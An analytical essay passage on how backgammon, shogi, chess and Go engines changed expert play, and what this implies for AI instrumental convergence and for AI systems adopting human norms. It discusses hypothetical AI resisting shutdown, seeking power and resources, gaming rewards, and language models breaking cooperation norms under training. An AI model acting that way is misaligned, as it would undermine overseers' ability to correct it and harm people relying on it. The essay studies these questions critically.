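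*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play. An early version received only the positions of the checkers and reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. The versions that nearly matched world champions also received hand-made inputs that encoded expert concepts. TD-Gammon therefore relied more on human knowledge than AlphaZero did, although Tesauro did not train it on expert games or tell it how to play particular rolls.

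TD-Gammon's best-known effect on human play was on the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Experts played the larger number by bringing a checker down from the 13-point, and the 1 by moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point, which is called slotting. If the opponent misses the lone checker, the player can probably cover it on the next turn and hold a very valuable point. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it. TD-Gammon preferred splitting, which uses the 1 to move one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point.

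In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published TD-Gammon's analysis in a backgammon magazine. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it. Tesauro reports that by 1995 nearly everyone split and the slot had virtually disappeared from tournament play.

Robertie (2006), in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls*, gives a later verdict based on stronger programs. The gaps in the table come from Keith (2006), in *How to Play the Opening Rolls*, and are in points per game, with a normal win worth one point:

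| Roll | Old move | TD-Gammon's move | Later verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | 13/11, 6/5 (slot) | 13/11, 24/23 (split) | Slot | 0.0043 |
| 4-1 | 13/9, 6/5 (slot) | 13/9, 24/23 (split) | Split | 0.0087 |
| 5-1 | 13/8, 6/5 (slot) | 13/8, 24/23 (split) | Split slightly better, slot reasonable | 0.0087 |

Robertie says that slotting with 4-1 is wrong by a substantial margin, but in Keith's figures the slot trails by no more with 4-1 than with 5-1. Either way, the differences are tiny. A later program, eXtreme Gammon, still rates the slot slightly higher with 2-1 at one match score, for which its *Opening at 4 away* lists wins in 50.37% of games for the slot and 49.97% for the split.

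The early programs probably underrated slotting because they played back games badly. A back game is a defence from deep in the opponent's territory, and it often follows when the opponent hits a slot. Backgammon Galore's *Opening Rolls* warned that this weakness could distort the programs' results. As newer programs improved at back games, the estimated value of all the slotting moves rose. Jellyfish, another early neural engine, had also preferred the split, so agreement between the two engines did not guarantee that they were right.

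Players had split with 2-1 for at least a century and a half before the 1970s, when a new generation, including many chess players, adopted a more ambitious style and switched to the slot. Experts later went back to the split and then, with 2-1, to the slot again. The two plays differ by about four points in a thousand games.

They could never have settled this from their own results, because they would have needed about 1.6 million games with each move. This estimate adapts the formula to backgammon scores and uses the share of gammons in Keith's figures. Computer rollouts have an advantage because a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice. Backgammon Galore's *Rollouts of Opening Moves* used 46,656 games for most moves and a method of cancelling out much of the luck, which brought the standard error below 0.001 points. The whole set took more than seven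 months. The standard error reflects only the luck of the dice, though, so more games won't correct for a program that misplays the resulting positions.

### Large gaps, small gaps and old mistakes

Keith also surveyed how people, mostly advanced players and experts, played each opening roll on an internet server between 1994 and 2004. With 3-1, 4-2, 6-1 and 6-5, at least 99% chose the computer's move. With 6-4, where the top three moves are within 0.01 points of each other, people divided 37%, 35% and 27%. The gaps between the best and next best moves are much larger for the four rolls on which people agreed. For 6-1, eXtreme Gammon's *Opening at 1 away* gives the best move a 53.47% chance of winning at one match score and the next best 48.87%.

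Many of these players had probably learned from programs, so the survey alone doesn't show that people found the clear moves independently. But Keith quotes books from 1969 to 1974 that already recommend the same moves for 4-2, 6-1 and 6-5, as the payoff explanation predicts.

People may still agree with each other about near-ties, but their agreement will mean less. In 1984 Robertie asked sixteen experts how to play 5-2, and all gave the same answer. Later rollouts put that move 0.0055 points behind a split that the leading books had warned against. Keith says expert opinion had been "dead wrong" for decades, which is a little harsh for such a small difference.

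The roll 5-3 is harder to explain. In the 1970s many players brought two checkers down from the 13-point when they could have made their 3-point. They thought that a point so deep in their own home board did little to block the opponent. This choice lost them about 0.06 points, fourteen times the gap for 2-1 and more than the gap for 6-5, which people got right. Evidently we can't predict which moves experts will misjudge from the size of the gap alone. A persuasive general theory can mislead them even in a position that occurs at the start of every game.

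Still, players corrected the 5-3 mistake during the 1980s, before TD-Gammon existed, while the smaller 5-2 mistake lasted until the 1990s. This fits the idea that players correct larger errors sooner, although two rolls are too few to establish it.

Away from the opening, experts missed much larger differences. In the final match of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made an obvious-looking move that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's top choice was a move none of them had suggested, and its rollout estimated that this move was better by nearly a tenth of a point. Players meet the opening position in every game but may never see a particular middle-game position twice, so they have to rely on general principles in the middle game. This supports the exploration explanation, although the estimate came from the same program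 that recommended the move.

Exploration may also help explain why TD-Gammon learned so well. Tesauro points out that dice force a self-taught program into many different positions. Without dice, the program might settle on a terrible strategy that seems to work because it plays only a narrow range of games against itself. KataGo's trouble with rings is a milder example of this problem.

### Shogi: kings in the centre

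In shogi, players can drop pieces they have captured back onto the board as their own. Attackers therefore don't run out of material as easily as in chess, and traditional theory advises players to build a solid shelter and move the king into it. AlphaZero learned shogi by self-play and overtook Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, in under two hours. Silver and colleagues report that it then won 90 of 100 games against Elmo and lost eight.

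Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major shogi titles, said that some of AlphaZero's moves, such as bringing the king to the centre of the board, went against shogi theory and seemed to put it in a perilous position. But "incredibly it remains in control of the board", he said (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

Human players have since moved in this direction, but AlphaZero may have had little to do with it. Kosaku compared professional games with those of the leading shogi programs and credits the change mainly to Ponanza and Elmo. Until about 2014, most strong programs learned from human games and played the openings that people liked, so their agreement with professionals was not evidence that they had converged independently. In 2017, Ponanza won with gangi, an old formation that leaves the king near the centre with room to escape in either direction.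 Professionals played gangi in 23 official games in 2016 and in 120 in 2017.

The yagura, a traditional defensive formation in shogi, appeared in 327 games in 2016 and only 127 in 2018, then recovered to 408 by 2021 in a different form. Both players used to shelter their kings before fighting. Now the second player often attacks first, sometimes with the king still on its starting square, which textbooks had advised against. Sota Fujii won a title-match game this way in July 2021.

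Professionals cut back on other openings that programs rate poorly. One is Side Pawn Capture, in which the second player gives up a pawn for quick development. It appeared in 420 games in 2015 and 94 in 2021. In Kamimura's *The Circumstances of Side Pawn Capture*, a professional who likes the opening compares choosing it as second player to starting a race behind the line.

Professional shogi players kept playing the ranging rook, in which a player moves the rook sideways early on, even though several strong programs deduct 100 to 200 evaluation points for that move alone. Its share of professional games fell from 52% in 2011 to 42% in 2015, but most of that decline came before the period when Kosaku thinks programs had much influence. The share was still 40% in 2021.

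Kosaku suggests that ranging rook games last longer and give human opponents more chances to make a mistake, so a small early disadvantage matters less. Fujii's games against the ranging rook did run longer, at about 120 moves compared with about 105 in his other games. But Fujii is one exceptional player, and longer games don't necessarily produce more comebacks.

The value of moving first depends more clearly on who is playing, because engines can keep an advantage that people often lose. Shogi professionals won 53% of their games when they moved first between 2011 and 2021. In the eight-program final of the 2026 computer championship, the program that moved first won 83.9% of the games, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *ai programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. A final of that size has only 28 games, but chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

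This can also make copying an engine's opening risky. An essay from リクルート進学総研 (2026), a Japanese education research institute, observes that even experienced professionals become prone to mistakes once an opponent leaves the lines they have prepared with a program. The writer compares this to being set down by helicopter at 1,000 metres and told to climb from there.

### Which explanations survive

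The size of the payoff difference explains most of the pattern in chess and backgammon, provided it is measured in games between players of the strength in question. Payoffs under perfect play would predict that professionals should give up the ranging rook and that theorists should have recognised the bishops' ending as a win much earlier, while payoffs based on human results can account for why neither happened. But nobody has measured most of these human payoffs separately, which makes it easy to call a difference small just because people ignored it.

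Exploration remains a separate requirement, and KataGo's handling of rings is the best evidence for it. In human play, the effect of exploration is harder to separate from the effect of a move's reputation. People avoid a move because they think it is bad, and then lack the games that could change their minds, so a poorly explored opening usually also has a poor reputation. Dependence on expectations also remains a separate factor, because near-ties alone can't explain the failures in Hanabi.

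These cases don't show whether people depart from engines because the consequences of a choice come late, because people can't calculate well enough, or because the engine's choice gains them little against other people. Shogi might allow a test. Professionals gave up the Side Pawn Capture but kept the ranging rook, although programs rate both poorly. The Side Pawn Capture may punish mistakes sooner, require more exact calculation, or hurt results more in games between people. One could compare how often professionals recovered from the same engine-rated disadvantage in each opening, using games from before 2015, when programs had little influence on what they chose.

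## What the games imply about convergent instrumental goals

Engines and people mostly agree when one choice is much better than the others. The instrumental convergence thesis applies a similar idea to agents in general. It holds that some means are so widely useful that capable agents are likely to pursue them whatever they ultimately want.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom predicted

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, keep their goals from being modified, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he gives the example of a robot built to play good chess, which should try to stay switched on because it plays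 no chess when it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that the robot would also resist a change that made it play checkers too, since it would then play less chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. For example, an agent that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to gather as many physical resources as it could.

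Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom is therefore humble about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means. Bostrom does allow for exceptions. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, so an agent with access to good advice may not want more knowledge of its own. An agent might also change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. And he claims to predict only which instrumental values an agent will pursue, not its specific actions.

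### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for a simple kind of model, the Markov decision process. The model lists the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

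Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door opens into room A, which has no exit. The right door opens into a hall, from which the agent can enter room B or room C and stay there. If the rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possible goals. Room A is best in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. With nine rooms on the right, going right would be optimal for nine goals in ten.

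The proof relies on swapping rewards. If a goal favours the left door, exchanging the values of A and B produces a goal that favours the right door, so every left-door goal has a right-door partner. Goals in which C is best favour the right door both before and after the swap, so more goals favour the right door than the left.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

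where V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, room A has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

Being shut down is like entering room A, because it leaves the agent with nowhere else to go. The researchers apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the score with other reward functions. In their example, the player dies by going left and can reach thousands of outcomes by going elsewhere. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the original score.

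The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman engines rarely play optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption, extending the result to any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The claim that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others remains a conjecture. In some environments, gaining power is a detour for most goals.

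A more serious criticism concerns the word "most". The theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. If they want the agent in room A and training succeeds, it will go left every time, whatever the other goals favour. Turner and colleagues recognise that some goals are more likely than others, but reply that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That worry is reasonable, but it isn't part of the theorem. The theorem shows that power-seeking doesn't require human-like instincts, but it doesn't establish how likely a particular trained system is to seek power.

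### The argument from chess

AlphaZero looks like an example of convergent instrumental goals. Nothing in its training promoted human-like play, as McGrath and colleagues stress, yet it came to value material, mobility and king safety. Material resembles resources, since an extra rook is useful in attack, defence and the endgame. Mobility resembles the options in Turner's theorem, and king safety resembles self-preservation. Separate training runs arrived at similar piece values, so those values were not an accident of one network.

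AlphaZero also seems to have used material as a means to winning, because it learned to give up pieces when an attack was worth more. If material had been a goal in itself, AlphaZero should have given up pieces less often.

King safety is a weaker parallel than the other two. The rules define losing the game as losing the king, so protecting the king is close to being the goal itself. Checkmate doesn't endanger the engine, which then starts another game.

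Go, where territory seems the obvious resource to collect, complicates the parallel with resources. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that people expected a strong engine to build a visible lead. AlphaGo needed to win by only half a point, and its games against Lee Sedol often looked even to professionals until late. Yudkowsky later wondered whether these narrow margins were partly a quirk of the search method. An engine may therefore collect a useful resource only as far as it helps the engine win, and collect less of it than people would.

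### Many learners, one goal

All these players have the same goal, which is to win, so the games show that different learners find the same means to a shared goal. The thesis of convergent instrumental goals is a different claim, that agents will use the same means even when their final goals differ.

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AlphaZero runs | Random starting point | Goal, rules and network design |
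| AlphaZero and people | Learner | Goal and rules |
| AlphaZero on chess variants | Rules | Usually the goal |
| Ordinary and losing chess | Goal and some rules | Board and most moves |
| Pac-Man with various reward functions | Goal | Maze, ghosts and moves |

Chess supports one part of Bostrom's definition, that a convergent instrumental goal is useful in a wide range of situations. Extra material helps in most positions, whatever the plan. It helps a player promote a pawn or attack the king, and although one could call these different goals, the player pursues both in order to win.

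Chess also puts the players in conflict, since each side's gain is the other's loss, so capturing an opponent's piece usually helps. Outside such games, taking someone else's resources may leave an agent worse off, particularly if it could have traded with the owner.

### Could losing chess supply the missing test?

Retraining AlphaZero on rule variants changed its piece values, as described earlier, but nearly all the variants kept the same goal. One changed it slightly by counting stalemate as a win. These experiments therefore can't show whether a resource stays valuable when the goal changes.

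In losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. Captures are compulsory and the king is an ordinary piece. An engine trained on this game would presumably learn to treat much of its material as a burden. This would show that the usefulness of material depends on the goal, but it wouldn't refute Bostrom, whose claim covers a wide range of goals, not all of them.

Mobility would be more interesting to measure, because it might remain valuable even though the aim is reversed. A player with few moves is easier to force into captures. If mobility did remain valuable, keeping options open would seem useful for a wider range of goals than collecting pieces.

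However, the comparison would involve a rule change as well as a reversed goal, because without compulsory captures both players could refuse every piece on offer. Two goals are also a very small sample for judging what helps with most goals.

A better experiment would keep the rules and the opponent fixed and train many engines on unrelated goals. One engine might be trained to bring a knight to a corner, another to get stalemated, and a third to make the game last exactly sixty moves. Researchers could then estimate each engine's piece values. If the queen's value were high for most engines, that would be direct evidence for convergence.

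The result would depend on how the researchers chose the goals. With goals that reward arbitrary positions, as in Turner's theorem, many engines might avoid captures altogether, because a capture is irreversible and reduces the number of positions that can still arise. Having many options in Turner's sense is therefore different from being ahead in material. The Pac-Man example comes closest to this experiment, but it is a proof about optimal play and didn't require training an engine.

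### What an engine can't do

AlphaZero can only choose moves on the board, so it cannot buy a computer or prevent someone from switching it off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University site, uses this limit as an objection to Omohundro. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined, so the program cannot, by definition, pursue that goal by acting outside that space.

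This seems right about AlphaZero, but it limits what we can learn from AlphaZero in either direction. An engine with no way to resist being switched off is not evidence that a more capable system wouldn't resist. The post itself mentions programs with a wider search space. Today's AI agents can write and run software, and some have internet access, so an argument from definition no longer settles the question for them.

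The rules of chess are also complete and known to everyone, and the result of each game is certain once it ends, so a chess engine has nothing left to check after checkmate. By contrast, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If using resources had no downside for the agent, it could keep using them to check that there really are 32.

Games also provide feedback unusually easily. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders point out that a computer can play a move and work out the winner with very little time and computation, which allowed AlphaZero to learn from millions of games in hours. They contrast this with Waymo, which had spent 14 years on self-driving cars without matching human drivers. That comparison is out of date. Waymo now reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, so slow and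 expensive feedback delayed the learning but did not prevent it.

Finally, the reward in chess is exactly what people want from a chess engine, so a surprising move is either good or a mistake. In other tasks, designers often reward something that only approximates what they want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that the optimisation that produced new ideas in games can also find solutions that satisfy the letter of a reward but violate its spirit.

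### Few surprises or many?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take chess as evidence that superhuman skill looks familiar. AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to winning. It controls the centre, captures pieces and protects its king, as people do, but more effectively and consistently. Most of its moves make sense to experts, at least after playing through a few variations. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a superintelligent adviser on paperclip production to recommend good equipment, cheap metal and economies of scale, because physical laws would constrain it as they constrain us.

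They add that skill may not make up for a bad start. AlphaZero's rating is about 3500 Elo and a pawn is worth roughly 200 points, so they estimate that playing without a queen would reduce its rating to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win easily. This estimate extrapolates from the value of one pawn, which may not scale to a queen. Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo is better evidence that a head start can offset superhuman skill, though his two-stone handicap was only just enough.

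Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. Professionals thought it was making mistakes when it was winning. He argued that if a person prefers one move and a much stronger engine plays another, we should conclude that the person has misjudged one of them. Seeing the engine's move may not explain why it works, just as someone in the eleventh century who saw a diagram of an air conditioner would not know why it cools a house, because they would lack the physics. Yudkowsky expected superhuman reasoning to be even more surprising in the real world than in Go, which has simple rules that people fully understand.

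AlphaGo Zero strengthened Yudkowsky's view. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he emphasised that the engine discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and became stronger within days. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but noted that people still needed centuries to learn it.

Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of game. Chess engines left most of the popular openings in place, while Go engines led professionals to replace most of their favourite corner patterns. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that AlphaZero hasn't revolutionised human chess, but players had been learning from strong engines for years before it appeared, so it had less to change.

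The two sides are also predicting different things, with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mostly right about general aims and Yudkowsky mostly right about particular moves. Schut and colleagues suggest that superhuman ability can come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, or from knowledge people don't have. The grandmasters in their experiment solved only a quarter of the puzzles at first, although the two solutions described earlier used familiar ideas. That fits Bostrom's caution that people may be able to predict an agent's instrumental values but not its actions.

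Both readings go too far in places. AlphaGo Zero started without human knowledge but rediscovered some of it, including five common joseki, so "discarded" describes its training better than its play. An engine's odd move is also sometimes just bad, as when amateurs can see that KataGo is about to lose a large ring of stones. Yudkowsky allowed for this after AlphaGo lost game four to Lee, when he called it probably "superhuman with bugs". On the other side, chess is weak evidence that a superhuman design for a fusion power plant, another of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's examples, would look familiar. People had studied chess for centuries under rules they knew completely, and they know much less about fusion power.

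### Hanson's reply and the evidence to 2026

Yudkowsky was also continuing an older debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system rapidly overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson replied to the AlphaGo argument in *How Different AGI Software*. He wrote that small teams often make sudden progress on a single product, such as a Go program. Software with near-human ability across the whole economy would be more like a nation in its range of abilities, and nations improve steadily through many small innovations. He therefore saw AlphaGo as no clear exception to the usual pattern. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, his view of intelligence could change if single innovations greatly improved a system's performance.

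Later progress has supported Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and a lot of computing power to beat many specialised programs. General-purpose models can now write software and prove new theorems, so Hanson's argument that Go is narrow is weaker than it was. But no company has pulled far ahead of the others, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are only months behind.

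None of this tests the thesis about instrumental goals very directly. Turner and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet into computers. AI systems have since proved new theorems without doing anything like this. But we can't infer much about a system that needs extreme resources and could get them from one that doesn't need them or can't get them.

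Today's general-purpose models are also harder to interpret than AlphaZero because they learn from human writing. If such a model tries to gain resources or avoid being switched off, the behavior may come from reasoning that this would help, or from imitating the people and fictional machines in its training text. AlphaZero could not have copied its piece values from anyone, but it had only one goal.

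## What the games imply about convergence on human norms

An agent that gathers resources because they are useful might keep its promises for the same reason. Some people therefore hope that capable AI systems will arrive at human norms by themselves. This hope combines three claims:

1. Capable agents will find cooperation useful.
2. They will settle on the particular norms that people have.
3. They will keep those norms even when breaking them pays.

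Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A con artist profits from cooperation and understands the norms of honest trade very well, but breaks them when there is something to gain. A society with unfamiliar ideas about fairness may keep its own norms even when that requires great sacrifice.

### Arguments for convergence

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's:

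| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod described two tournaments in which computer programs played this game repeatedly with the same partner. A very simple program called tit for tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move.

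Repetition changes what pays. Suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another one, and that a partner who has been betrayed once never cooperates again. Lasting cooperation earns 3/(1 − w) points on average. Betrayal earns 5 points now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good if

w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

Reputation extends the argument to strangers, because people may refuse to deal with someone who has cheated others. None of this requires kindness. But people wrote the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, so the programs' success isn't a rediscovery in the way AlphaZero's piece values are.

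Repeated play can also support unfair arrangements. If A defects in every fourth round and B always cooperates, A averages 3.5 points and B 2.25. B still does better than under mutual defection, so if both players are patient enough, the threat of ending the arrangement can sustain it. Repetition can therefore explain why agents would cooperate, but it doesn't determine the terms.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive the terms as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, he argued that self-interested people do better if they are disposed to keep agreements with others who have the same disposition, because they can then trust each other. In the 2013 version of his theory, they compare possible agreements by each party's proportionate gain:

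(payoff − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

A party's minimum is what it would have with none of the benefits of cooperation, and its maximum is what it would have with all of them. Rational cooperators choose the agreement that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

Suppose A could gain up to 10 points from cooperation and B up to 40, both minimums are zero, and only two deals are available. One gives A 5 and B 20, half the maximum for each. The other gives A 4 and B 30, or 40% and 75% of their maximums. Gauthier's rule selects the first deal. A rival rule from the mathematician John Nash maximises the product of the two gains and selects the second (120 against 100). Gauthier could reply that only his rule is rational, but until bargainers agree on that, they need something like a convention to choose between the rules.

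Some moral realists expect convergence for a different reason. They believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and that careful reasoners will eventually find them, much as mathematicians find theorems. One piece of evidence for this is that people often change their moral views after hearing arguments their earlier selves would have accepted. But those people start with similar brains and often similar cultures, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of minds. An agent could also discover a moral truth and not care about it.

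### Arguments for contingency

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think kindness depended on accidents. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book on superintelligence, they suggest that early humans needed to predict friends and rivals and used their own brains as a model. Simulating other people made them feel some of what those people felt, which is why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their own toe. An AI system doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

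Even evolution might have produced different norms. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were better at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. These aliens might help relatives in exact proportion to shared ancestry and form other alliances only by explicit agreement, without developing general goodwill.

Human norms were also shaped by accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, contributed to the end of most slavery. They would like to believe that humanity would have ended it anyway, but doubt it. As with human Go openings, there is only one history to study, so the argument is a better reason to doubt convergence than to be confident that it would fail.

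Their best comparison is with a robot arm, which can lift things without skin or blood. Similarly, an agent without empathy could still cooperate for as long as cooperation benefited it. The argument is therefore strongest against the claim that agents will keep norms even when doing so is against their interests.

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the expectation that ideal reasoners would agree. They see norms as practical tools for living together despite lasting disagreement. Fairness, for example, can mean equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank, and each idea supports different institutions.

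They also argue that people can't easily tell an important rule from a "silly" one, because others may punish both kinds of violation in the same way. Go players had similar trouble judging the exchanges that AlphaGo left out of the 3-3 invasion. An engine could compare the two versions by their effect on winning, but no comparable score exists for a society's norms.

Leibo and colleagues go further and prefer not to assume convergence even on questions of fact. This seems too strong for the games, where a calculation could correct the old verdict on the chess endgame of two bishops against a knight. But that case gives no reason to think a longer calculation could decide between sharing equally and rewarding effort.

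### How far the games test these claims

Seven-player Diplomacy can test whether agents find cooperation useful, unlike chess and Go, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Copies of DORA, a Diplomacy agent, apparently learned to coordinate with each other through self-play, which supports the idea that capable agents will cooperate when it benefits them. Hanabi is less informative because its players share a score, which makes cooperation the goal from the start.

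Both games are evidence against expecting agents to settle on particular human norms, insofar as those norms are arbitrary, because the habits engines developed in self-play often failed with players they hadn't trained with. Agents should more easily rediscover human norms that are nearly the only way to solve a problem, as chess engines rediscovered piece values.

No game in the earlier sections tests whether an engine will follow a norm when breaking it would improve its result. AlphaZero can't cheat at chess because it can choose only from legal moves. In Hanabi, a player gains nothing by betraying a partner. A Diplomacy player can attack a neighbour who expected support, but in the version without messages, that player never promised anything.

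Self-play training gives some reason for pessimism about convergence on human norms, because it would tend to remove a norm if keeping it lowered the engine's score. A norm could survive if other players punished violations strongly enough that keeping it gave the engine a higher score than breaking it.

### Is a promise more like a strategy or a convention?

The philosopher David Hume described two neighbours whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs help with the harvest, but the one whose corn ripens later can't be sure the other will return the favour. If neither helps, both lose their harvests. A promise solves the problem if the neighbours can rely on it.

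Hume thought that promises make no sense before people have a convention of promising (Pomona College, *Hume on Promises*, 2023). The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues instead that the duty to keep a promise comes from moral principles about how people may treat one another's expectations, and that these principles don't depend on a convention (Pomona College, *Criticism of Hume on Promises*, 2023). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises lists two more families of theory, one that treats promising as a power to bind oneself directly and one that treats it as a joint commitment.

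To predict what other agents would do, it helps to separate the problem they face from how they solve it. Agents that act at different times and can't watch each other will often need some way to make their future behavior reliable. That need comes from their situation, much as the value of corners in Go comes from the edges of the board. But the words or gestures that count as a promise are arbitrary, and the exceptions are too, to some degree. A society could excuse people from a promise when circumstances change, require them to pay compensation, or allow no exceptions.

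AI systems may not even need promises. Two programs might solve the neighbours' problem without anything like a sense of obligation, by inspecting each other's code or placing a payment with a third party that releases it automatically. Promise-keeping therefore seems to serve a strategically useful purpose, though its details are closer to convention, and an agent could serve that purpose without adopting the human norm.

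### What changes when one side is much stronger

The argument from repeated dealings relies on each side being able to hurt the other by walking away. Suppose A is so capable that it earns 2.9 points per round after cooperation ends, where before it earned 1. The chance of another round must then be at least

(5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9) = 0.95,

or 95% where 50% used to be enough. If A can earn more than 3 points without B's cooperation, betrayal pays however long the relationship would have lasted.

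Bargaining has a similar problem. If the parties start from whatever they can get by force, the stronger one can demand better terms. The philosopher John Rawls called this principle "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier tried to rule it out by requiring that no one's starting position come from making others worse off. Someone who is already much stronger may have no selfish reason to accept that requirement.

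Critics also object that such theories leave out anyone who can neither contribute to cooperation nor threaten to disrupt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives severely disabled people, the global poor and animals as examples. People could be in the same position relative to a far more capable AI system. Other powerful agents might still punish the system for mistreating people, but only if those agents cared about people or about the norm.

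Many people protect those who can't repay or threaten them, which reciprocity explains poorly. Empathy and universalism explain it better, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider those traits accidental. Self-play offers no evidence about whether a stronger party will protect a weaker one, because the same network plays both sides and neither is permanently weaker.

### Inherited norms in language models

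Today's language models first learned about norms by predicting human writing, which is full of promises, apologies and arguments about fairness. If a model keeps a promise, it probably inherited that behavior from this text, much as the 2016 AlphaGo learned human joseki from human games, so language models are poor evidence of independent convergence. An inherited norm that lasts may still be just as good as a rediscovered one for the people who have to live with the models.

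Developers then train the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. This can strengthen an inherited norm such as honesty if the rewards favour it, but may weaken the norm if they favour only finishing the task, much as ordinary self-play led a Diplomacy engine away from the human games it had started with.

Developers often limit such drift with a penalty like the one in Diplodocus, whose formula suggests how much protection this gives. Suppose a model starts with a 99% chance of keeping its word and a 1% chance of breaking it. After training, it is more likely to break its word than keep it if the advantage of doing so exceeds λ · log 99, or about 4.6λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. If results run from 0 to 1, this threshold is 0.46 when λ is 0.1 and 0.046 when λ is 0.01.

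Language models' inherited likeness to humans is also imperfect. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that people cooperated in 20% to 50% of choices across studies of the prisoner's dilemma, while every language model tested cooperated either far more often or not at all. A humanlike rate of cooperation also doesn't require human values, since a simple learning rule that repeats previously rewarded choices more often cooperated in 42% of rounds of the repeated game.

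In the same study, models contributed to a shared fund and could pay to punish other players, an option meant to sustain contributions. Contributions fell the most among the models that spent the most on punishment. These models had apparently picked up the practice of punishing, but it did not sustain their contributions.

Other models cooperate even when it can't help anyone. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models could contribute to preventing a shared loss. When asked separately, several ranked the options correctly and changed the ranking when the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount. Two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. This looks more like a fixed habit than a strategy or a considered moral choice.

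*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. These models usually receive additional reinforcement learning, which could have eroded their adherence to human norms. But they also reach answers differently from other models, so the cause is hard to isolate.

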